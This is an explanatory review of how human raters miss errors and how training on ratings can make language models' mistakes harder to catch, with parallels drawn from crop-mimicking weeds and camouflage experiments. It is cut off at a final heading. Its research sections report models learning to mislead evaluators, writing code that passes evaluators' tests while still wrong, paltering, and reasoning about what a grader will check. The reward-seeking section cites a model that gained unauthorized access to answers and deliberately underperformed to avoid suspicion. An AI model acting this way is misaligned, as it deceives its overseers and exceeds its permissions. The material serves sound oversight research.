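People can also look straight at an error and miss it because their attention is on another task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small growths. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists didn't see it. They scrolled past it more than four times on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, and all of them saw it when the researchers showed them the image again. Drew told National Geographic that eye tracking showed most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

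The gorilla was in a scan, but *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in text. The researchers gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe anything abnormal. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For about half of the physicians, the sentence described a normal eye examination, and 22% of them noticed it. For the rest, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* ("Don't blink, don't even blink"), and 75% noticed it.

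The physicians may have noticed the eye examination more often than this, since some might not have thought it worth mentioning. Even so, the gap is large, and the sentence that matched the surrounding text was harder to spot. This is only a prediction for language models, but a false statement that uses the right vocabulary and stays on topic should get past more raters than one that sounds out of place.

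Expertise doesn't reliably prevent these misses. The radiologists in Drew's study did slightly better than the 25 untrained adults, all of whom missed the gorilla. But Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They think this is because analysts learn to filter out whatever doesn't bear on the match. Kates and colleagues found no significant difference between senior physicians and those still in training.

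Finding one problem can also make people miss another. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, reports that radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image become less likely to notice others. A rater who has just caught a misspelled name might likewise relax and miss the wrong date beside it. A rater whose instructions stress tone and formatting might miss a false claim. These are reasonable guesses about raters, but none of these studies tested them.

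### Errors that something else outweighs

In other cases raters consider whether an output is correct, but base their answer on something other than the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write in a cautious tone, an assertive tone or their usual one. Crowdworkers marked which outputs contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample.

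| Tone | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, which had the most. If every error they marked was real, they missed about 43% of the wrong outputs in the cautious group and about 91% in the assertive group. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only part of what the crowdworkers saw and were not neutral about their own hypothesis.

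Besides tone, lack of time was probably another reason. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but were paid £0.60 per pair of outputs. At the median rate of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes to check each pair for several kinds of error, and a rater with no time to look up a fact has little to judge it by except how the text sounds.

Raters' general impressions of an output can also lower the scores they give it on specific criteria. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated it as less factual as well as less relevant, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

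Explanations can mislead in a similar way. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. The programmers judged whether AI-written assertions about working functions were right. One function listed the items that two lists had in common, each only once. The wrong assertion about it looked sensible, but it required any item that appeared twice in the first list to appear twice in the result.

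The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions. They were right about 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were equally confident about both kinds. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. Inaccurate explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

These programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. The difference, 0.23, is what Rad and colleagues call J when they describe automatic checkers. Because J is positive, training could average out the programmers' mistakes if they were random, but interviews with ten programmers suggest that they are not entirely random. Those interviewed often compared an assertion with the function's description piece by piece, and this method can miss faulty logic in an assertion that mentions all the right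 things.

Programmers also missed errors when they could run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. All of them tested at least some of the code, yet they overlooked 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven said that clear, thorough explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missed errors, but with twelve people, only a strong link would have shown up. ChatGPT then also made far more mistakes than current models do, so the reasons people gave are more useful now than the 39% rate.

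### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

Raters might also favor agreement over accuracy. Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using GPT-4 to label each pair of responses on 23 features and then measuring which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful responses.

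The problem with measuring agreement is that users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Anthropic dataset and added two others, using an AI grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

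These gaps were often largest where the user deserved agreement, but there were exceptions that depended on the dataset. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people in Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, and in Community Alignment people slightly favored the less agreeable response. A general taste for flattery now looks like a weaker explanation than it did in 2023. The results may depend on who the raters are and what question they have to answer.

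A rater who prefers an agreeable answer may have noticed that it contains a false claim. Similarly, when Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with the errors that a separate group had marked, they found that refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Training on overall scores would therefore only weakly discourage factual errors, including those that people can spot.

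### What raters catch reliably

Raters are good at noticing problems that are plain from the text. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers scored a response to the wrong prompt lower than the response it was paired with more than 97% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.64 on factual errors, which usually take outside knowledge or a search to catch.

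They also do much better when they know where to look. Participants in the coding study readily identified the defects that failed the automatic checks. Before their experiment, Kates et al. asked some colleagues to look for the inserted sentence, and those colleagues found it easily.

Even where raters miss many errors, their judgments usually carry some information. Most crowdworkers chose a well-explained correction over a persuasive falsehood, and Kabir's programmers preferred the human answers 65% of the time. The EduPanel experts missed more than half of the planted errors, but they still tended to agree less with a planted score than with a sound one. When one of each was picked at random, their ratings favored the sound score 77% of the time.

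## Does training on ratings make a language model's errors harder to catch?

To find out how training on people's judgments changes a model, researchers have to compare its outputs before and after training. Studies in which people judge fixed outputs can't show this.

Errors can become harder to catch because hidden errors become more common overall, or mainly because they become a larger share of the errors that remain, as in the worked example where raters had no preference for hidden errors. If training also taught the model to get more questions right, hidden errors could become rarer overall and still make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Some studies measure neither how common hidden errors are nor their share, and show only that training makes a model say what people like to hear.

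### The same questions, before and after

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, one for reading comprehension and one for programming, and paid people to judge each model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the researchers kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

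Wen and colleagues tried three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers and the arguments for them.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by the public on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

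The programming reward imitates how people evaluated programs, despite looking crude. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups had passed a practice round that removed careless evaluators, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which outputs came from the trained model, and no one judged the same question twice.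 Their verdicts were used only to measure the effect of training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Miss rate on wrong outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

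People approved of more outputs after training, although accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The miss rates therefore rose because the model's wrong answers to the same questions had become more convincing, not because it failed on different questions.

Hidden errors, meaning wrong outputs that raters approved, also became more common as a share of all outputs. If accuracy stayed constant, the change in approval is the increase in wrongly approved outputs minus the increase in wrongly rejected ones. The change in the raters' error rate is the sum of those two increases, so averaging the change in approval and the change in error rate gives the increase in wrongly approved outputs. That increase is about 11 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general one and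 14 in programming.

When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing. If about half the answers were correct, J (how often people accept correct answers minus how often they accept wrong ones) fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. In that case, the theory Rad and colleagues developed for automatic checkers implies that another round of training on these people's verdicts would have favored wrong answers.

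The result held for most evaluators. Error rates rose for 71% of them with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, although the programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Evaluators also tried as hard as before. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

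### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the reading model already invented evidence, but it often did so badly. Its quotations could be nonsensical or irrelevant, and in one case it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their flaws subtler. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotations.

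One question was about what redirecting money to open-access journals could do. Both the original model and the trained version chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more funds. The original gave a general argument about costs, while the trained version supplied what looked like quotations, with named economists and sums in the billions. An evaluator agreed with the trained version, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

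Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the trained model could pass all three to five. The evaluators wrote these tests after training had finished, so the model must have learned something general about which cases simple tests cover.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one pair, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. But evaluators could easily find the mistake in the original model's program because it was in a separate function. The trained model's program used nested loops that were hard to follow, so evaluators wrote tests instead, and the program passed all of them.

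Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer such mistakes. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give every customer change. The original model's program referred to earlier customers without checking that there were any, and evaluators quickly noticed. The trained model's program included the check and passed five of the evaluator's tests, but it was still wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues had found that programmers miss defects mostly because they look in the wrong place, and here training had removed mistakes from the places where people look.

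Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Similar probes had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when its input contained a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. This could mean that the model had no distinct internal state for misleading people, but a poorly chosen probe would give the same result.

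### Training on the truth instead

Reinforcement learning might make errors more convincing regardless of what it rewards. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding a reading answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

Accuracy now improved, and the miss rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. In reading, training did not reward the model for better arguments, so its arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. Because the training algorithm and starting models were the same, this is good evidence that the reward caused most of the original effect.

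### Could the model have learned to be right?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) raised a serious criticism of the reading experiment. They had planned to build on the study, and they reproduced its training results for the general reward. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

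The cause was in the code. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. The language model therefore usually had too little information to work out the right answer, and the reward model had too little to check it. In terms of the covariance rule, the correctness of an answer had almost no effect on the score, but the persuasiveness of the argument did affect it.

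Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 couldn't process texts that long. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found almost no gain. Their training curves show a rise from 36% to 70%, part of which may reflect the model learning to finish its answers in the required format.

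Next, they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, as in the original study, but kept the new language model and instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains why the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly. In their reproduction of the original study, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it didn't. The decline must also have depended on the older model or the original instructions, which suggests that it was fragile.

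Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were deliberate design choices. They argued that a rater with little time can't check a long article either, and that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs. The point about raters is reasonable, since a reward model without the story resembles a rater who compares two summaries of a lease without seeing the lease. But the paper mentioned neither restriction and described its methods as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally give the model the text that contains them. The reading results therefore show what can happen when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts, and they probably overstate the effect in ordinary training.

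The criticism weakens the programming result less. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues thought this could explain part of the effect but would have been somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. The programming reward also depended on what a program did, because it had to pass two real tests. This makes the programming result the better evidence of the two, even though it rests on ten evaluators.

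In Zhang's experiment with weak tests, by contrast, incorrect programs that passed did not become a larger share of outputs, possibly because the models already wrote programs that passed the weak tests before training. The programs in Wen's study often failed an evaluator's first test, so the models had more room to improve at passing simple tests without writing correct programs. Zhang also didn't ask people to judge the programs, so tangled code would not have affected the result.

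### Accuracy can rise while errors get harder to catch

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings and showed that RLHF can make a model more accurate when it has the information it needs. They didn't repeat the human study, so they didn't measure whether people could catch the remaining errors, which can't be inferred from higher accuracy.

In the repaired experiment, 51% of answers were wrong before training and 28% after. If the miss rate rose as it did in the original experiment, from 47% to 70%, people would have missed about 24 wrong answers in every 100 outputs before training and about 20 after. Users would receive fewer hidden errors, but human checks would catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. If the miss rate had stayed at 47%, people would have missed only about 13 in every 100 after training. The repaired experiment does not show which case is closer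 to the truth.

Other limits affect all three of Wen's settings. The models are small and old, and larger ones would make fewer mistakes on these tasks but might argue better for the mistakes they did make. Three minutes is also short for a 5,000-token passage, and evaluators with more time or skill might have caught many of the new errors. Wen and colleagues didn't vary time or skill. They also asked evaluators only whether an output was correct, and more detailed feedback might hold up better.

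Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but through feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgments of paid annotators. An annotator told to check an answer has a reason to look for errors, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up may just have liked the answer.

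### When the customer can't check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines satisfaction ratings. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth. The main experiment is set in a simulated shop, where a customer asks for a product with a feature such as an 8K screen and can see only the prices. The assistant may have information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way.

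Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common in the test, about 73% of the assistant's claims that the product had the feature were true before training, and only 39% were true after. The assistant accurately reported what information it had, or admitted that it had none, in about 71% of cases before training and 44% after. More than 80% of the trained model's responses still earned the top satisfaction score.

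Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each option as a measure of what it "believed". After RLHF, its claims to customers depended much less on these beliefs. The beliefs themselves changed less, so the model had not simply forgotten the facts. This differs from an honest mistake, where a model would give the same false answer when asked directly.

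The customer could check only the price, so every false claim about a feature was hidden at the time of rating. The experiment therefore shows that hidden errors became much more common, not just a larger share of a shrinking total. It doesn't show that the false claims became more convincing, since the design had already made them impossible to detect. The main text doesn't specify whether the satisfaction ratings used in training came from people or simulated customers. The result applies best to products that collect feedback before the user has found out whether the advice was good.

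Training also changed which kinds of misleading statement did the most harm. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse off customers were when a response contained "paltering", which means saying true things selectively to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A rater who checked each sentence of such a response for accuracy would find nothing wrong. With training, the estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, making it the most harmful of the four techniques measured. The harm from unsupported claims stayed at a little over 0.5.

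The reported frequency of paltering in the shop also rose by 57.8%, and that of unsupported claims by 55.6%. All four techniques increased by only about 4–10% on two other sets of prompts, which covered a range of AI assistants and political topics. These frequencies are less certain than the results about product features. A language model labeled the responses, and although it matched the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, the judges agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

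### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern in 32 already released models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They compared the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They asked each question in 15 ways and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant means the model declined or otherwise failed to answer.

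Zhou and colleagues found that models given further training to follow instructions were correct more often. But these models also avoided questions much less, and a larger share of all their responses were wrong. Many of the wrong answers looked sensible, and people asked to check outputs frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions.

Human ratings could produce this pattern. Hosking and colleagues found that people mark a response down more for refusing to answer than for a factual error. A model that can't answer a question reliably therefore scores higher by guessing than by refusing, and higher still if the rater can't tell that the guess is wrong. Refusals are easy to see, so training that replaces them with plausible guesses may make the model's failures harder to notice.

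But the study doesn't show that ratings caused the change. "Further training" covers several methods, and the BLOOM models learned to follow instructions from examples of many tasks, without human ratings. The three pairs of LLaMA 2 models isolate the effect of RLHF better because only one model in each pair went through it, though that model also received safety training. The study also counts rambling instead of answering as avoidance, so any method that teaches a raw model to answer will turn some avoidance into mistakes. The results show that wrong answers became more common and often looked plausible, but not that training on ratings made them harder to catch.

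Zhou and colleagues found another reason people might miss errors. The models did worse on questions that people find harder, but no model family had a range of easy questions on which people could safely stop checking. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Someone who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers has little reason to check its answer to 3913 + 92. The models tested date from 2020 to 2023, and current ones make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but as errors become rarer, people also have less reason to look for them.

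### Training to win an audience

Raters usually have instructions to judge quality, even if they follow them imperfectly, while an audience chooses what it likes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and measured how this affected the honesty of the models' messages.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in behavior |
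| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

These changes occurred even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Falsehoods became more common because they accompanied something the audience rewarded, as with the satisfaction ratings in the simulated shop. The increases are relative, so disinformation could have risen by 188.6% and still been rare.

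Dishonest messages became more common under pressure to please, but the experiment provides little evidence about hidden errors because the audiences weren't trying to judge accuracy. A voter who prefers a message may have missed a false claim in it, or may have noticed the claim and not cared. More careful checking would help only in the first case. The audiences were also simulated, so their weaknesses may not match those of real people.

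### Learning what the grader wants

Simple selection could explain the results of all these experiments. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and act on that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does what it expects the grader to reward. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In their experiment, later versions of an OpenAI model sided more with the grader.

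The versions came from a training run of o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

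The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it learned from any of the documents, so it apparently already behaved as though finishing the task was what counted. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty were enough to change this.

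A broader test used 14 coding evaluations involving harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. During training, the model generally became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preference over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The model's choices changed little when the documents described conflicting preferences between two other authorities. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, additional training on cheating its tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

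None of this evidence measures hidden errors, and o3 was graded in training by an automatic process, not a person, so the evidence applies only indirectly to human raters. If a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, it could also depend on what the model believes the grader overlooks. Teaching the model about one missed error might not help much, because it could correct that error and still look for others the grader would miss.

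Some models already reason about what a checker would notice. Højmark and colleagues describe early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculating about what a grader would probably check and adjusting their output accordingly. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

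## What evolves when predators or people remove only what they notice?

Some weeds have evolved to look like the crops around them, even though a weed can't predict what a farmer will check. Farmers pull up the weeds they recognize and spare the ones they mistake for crop plants, which then set seed. Biologists call this resemblance Vavilovian mimicry, after Nikolai Vavilov, an early twentieth-century Russian plant scientist.

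Weeding is a closer parallel to training on ratings than the hoverfly's mimicry of the wasp. A bird avoids wasps, but a farmer wants the crop, just as a rater wants correct answers. This limits how suspicious the farmer and the rater can be, because pulling up every doubtful seedling would destroy some of the crop, and rejecting every doubtful output would throw out some correct answers.

### Weeds that look like crops

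Rye began as a weed of wheat and barley in southwestern Asia. McElroy (2014) reports in *Vavilovian Mimicry* that its Turkish name means "the plant that torments the wheat and barley". Vavilov described Afghan farmers who swept rye ears out of their fields with brooms, and others who waited until the rye outgrew the wheat and then mowed off the tops. Early farmers who weeded by eye would have spared the rye plants that most resembled wheat. Nobody recorded this selection, so McElroy looks to living weeds for support.

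Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, usually sprawls along the ground and has red or purple stem bases. But in rice paddies, some of it grows upright with green stems, and farmers find it hard to tell from rice, especially at the seedling stage.

Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) compares the genomes of rice-like and ordinary forms of a weed, using 328 samples from the Yangtze basin. The rice-like form split from the ordinary one roughly 1,000 years ago. Its lower genetic diversity suggests that it descends from few survivors. The parts of its genome that show signs of selection include 87 genes thought to affect the plant's shape. One of them, LAZY1, helps control the angle of side shoots.

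The genomes show that selection acted on the plant's shape, but they can't show that farmers' weeding was the cause. The timing is consistent with weeding, because the region's population was growing quickly and needed more rice, so farmers may have weeded more intensively. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* reports that ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but that the rice-like form never became widespread in the country's main rice region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farmers rely on machines and don't weed by hand.

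Other ways of removing weeds favor other traits. Common vetch, a weed of lentil fields, normally has rounded seeds, but one form has flat seeds that farmers couldn't separate from lentils. Crossing the two forms gave three round-seeded plants for every flat-seeded one, the ratio expected if a single gene controls seed shape. Herbicides select for resistance, whatever the plant looks like. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, a survey of 737 barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 countries, found several resistance mutations. McElroy proposes counting herbicide resistance as Vavilovian mimicry, since the herbicide no longer separates the weed from the crop.

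### A plant that is harder to find where people collect it

*Fritillaria delavayi* is a small plant that grows among loose rocks in the mountains of southwestern China. People have used its bulb in medicine for more than 2,000 years. A kilogram of bulbs sells for about $480 and takes more than 3,500 plants to produce. In some places the leaves are bright green, and in others they are grey or brown like the surrounding rock.

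Niu, Stevens and Sun (2021), in *Commercial harvesting has driven the evolution of camouflage in an alpine plant*, measured how closely the leaves matched nearby rocks in eight populations. They then estimated how heavily people had collected each population in two ways:

- Village dealers' records for 2014–2019 gave the amount collected, which the researchers compared with the number of plants growing there. Heavier collection went with a closer color match (a correlation of −0.84 between collection and color difference).
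- The researchers timed how long it took to dig out a bulb. Plants were better camouflaged where digging was easy (a correlation of 0.68 between digging time and color difference).

One population was green even though its bulbs were fairly easy to dig out, but people did little collecting there. In an online game, 542 players searched photographs for the plants and took longer to find the ones that stood out less.

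The first correlation counts about 140 plants as separate data points, but dealers' records covered only seven populations, so the evidence is weaker than 140 independent data points would be. Grazing animals are another possible cause. Niu and colleagues saw few bite marks and know of no animal that eats the plant, which contains defensive chemicals, but they accept that they haven't ruled out grazing, especially in the past. Julien Renoult, an evolutionary biologist who wasn't involved, told Science News that the study was "quite convincing" and called it a first step.

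### Breeding from the moths that jays miss

An experiment can avoid these uncertainties by controlling which individuals breed. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) had four captive blue jays hunt digital moths on a computer screen. Each moth was a grey triangle about 6 millimeters high, with a pattern determined by a string of artificial genes.

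They ran the experiment as follows:

1. They started with 200 similar moths and showed each one to one of the jays, on a speckled background. Half of all the displays contained no moth.
2. A jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet. If it found nothing, it pecked a green circle to move on.
3. Moths that the jays overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to breed as the average moth they found. Among the moths they found, those that took longer to find had a small advantage.
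4. The computer combined the genes of pairs of parents and added random mutations to produce 200 new moths for the next day.

They repeated this for 100 generations, then went back to the original moths and ran the whole experiment twice more.

The preference in step 3 is mild, but it compounds. If jays miss 20% of the moths, those moths make up about 38% of the parents. Over three generations, a type that jays always missed would become about 16 times more common relative to a type they always found, ignoring mutation and the mixing of genes. This is close to the factor of 20 between approved and rejected outputs in the worked example with k = 3.

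Bond and Kamil measured camouflage by how closely a moth's mix of light and dark matched the background's. Their index rose from 0.47 to 0.60, or about 29%. The jays caused only part of this increase. Camouflage also rose somewhat in comparison lines where moths bred at random, because the original moths happened to match the background slightly less well than randomly bred moths do in the long run. But all three lines that the jays hunted ended up significantly better camouflaged than the random lines.

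In a second set of comparison lines, moths bred according to a formula based on the jays' average performance. The formula included how well each moth was camouflaged but not how common its pattern was. Camouflage improved even more in these lines. Real jays often overlooked unusual moths, which probably allowed some poorly camouflaged ones to survive.

The jays' average accuracy barely changed during each run, even though the moths became harder to find. Bond and Kamil found that jays were better at spotting a well-camouflaged moth when the other moths were also well camouflaged, so the birds apparently adjusted to the difficulty. Camouflage can therefore improve even while the miss rate stays steady. A reward model that stays fixed during training can't adjust this way, so the same selection should raise its miss rate, although this is a prediction about language models that the jay experiments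 can't establish.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers introduced a new type of moth so well hidden that the jays rarely found it, and it replaced every other type. Training differs because correct answers also earn approval and can keep their share of the model's answers, whereas the moths had no equivalent of a correct answer.

### People as the predators

Similar experiments with people are quicker to run. *CamoEvo* (Hancock and Troscianko, 2022) presents software in which people search for targets against photographs of natural backgrounds. In a demonstration, volunteers had up to 15 seconds to click on each of 24 triangles. The software kept and bred the third that took longest to find, and discarded the rest. Over 15 generations, the triangles took longer to find on all three backgrounds (heathland scrub, leaf litter and spring vegetation), though search times increased more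 slowly on spring vegetation. Hancock and Troscianko don't describe any control lines bred without selection, so this is weaker evidence than the jay experiment, but the triangles' average colors did move toward those of their backgrounds.

Selection doesn't always work this well. In *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*, Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024) used the same approach with wild birds, which flipped over patterned shells on trays of gravel to get food. The birds, mainly crows in one run and a robin in the other, faced 1,296 evolved shells over 11 to 16 generations. Camouflage improved only slightly and inconsistently. In one of the more successful populations, the average color difference from the gravel fell from 10.3 to 9.3, still well above the difference of 1 to 3 that is about the least birds can detect.

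To find out why, Briolat and colleagues had 12 people play a screen version. Half hunted targets that could start in the same wide range of colors as the shells, and half hunted targets limited to colors near those of the gravel. The researchers also simulated populations in which survival was random. With the limited range, the hunted targets grew closer to the gravel in color and brightness, while the randomly surviving ones drifted slightly away. With the wide range, selection by the players made the targets match the gravel no better than random survival did. The targets were so conspicuous that the players learned to find them faster than the targets evolved to hide.

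Selection by inspection therefore seems to work best when some of the starting variation is already hard to notice. Language models may meet this condition. A base policy has learned from human writing, so many of its errors already have the vocabulary and format of correct text. If the result carries over to language models, training on ratings should amplify these errors more readily than it makes obvious nonsense persuasive.

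### Do human players resemble real predators?

Biologists often use people as stand-ins for birds and other predators. Karpestam, Merilaita and Forsman (2013) checked whether this is justified in *Detection experiments with humans implicate visual predation*. They asked 54 people to find pictures of pygmy grasshoppers, which can be black, grey or striped, against photographs of unburnt, half-burnt or fully burnt ground. People found 73% of the grasshoppers overall. On unburnt ground they missed striped ones most often, and on fully burnt ground they missed black ones more often than grey ones.

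The researchers compared these results with an earlier study in which scientists painted live grasshoppers, released them and recaptured the survivors. Females painted in the colors that people found more often in the pictures also survived less well in the wild, but males did not show this pattern. With only three colors, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

In a broader comparison of 4,091 wild grasshoppers, black ones made up 45% of the population in recently burnt areas and 8% in unburnt ones. Across the nine combinations of color and habitat, those that people found more easily tended to be rarer (a correlation of −0.71), although half-burnt areas fit the pattern poorly. Karpestam and colleagues also cite a study of a related species that found no such link. How easily people find an animal can therefore be informative about its survival in the wild, but it isn't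 a reliable substitute for measuring survival.

Lighting, as well as background, affects how camouflage evolves. In *Shining a light on camouflage evolution*, Hancock, Cuthill and Troscianko (2026) had online players hunt 84 populations of targets for 20 generations, in 28 habitats under direct light, diffuse light or a mixture. Lighting changed the contrast of the evolved patterns, and its effect on their shapes and colors depended on the habitat's three-dimensional structure.

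### Three predictions for language models

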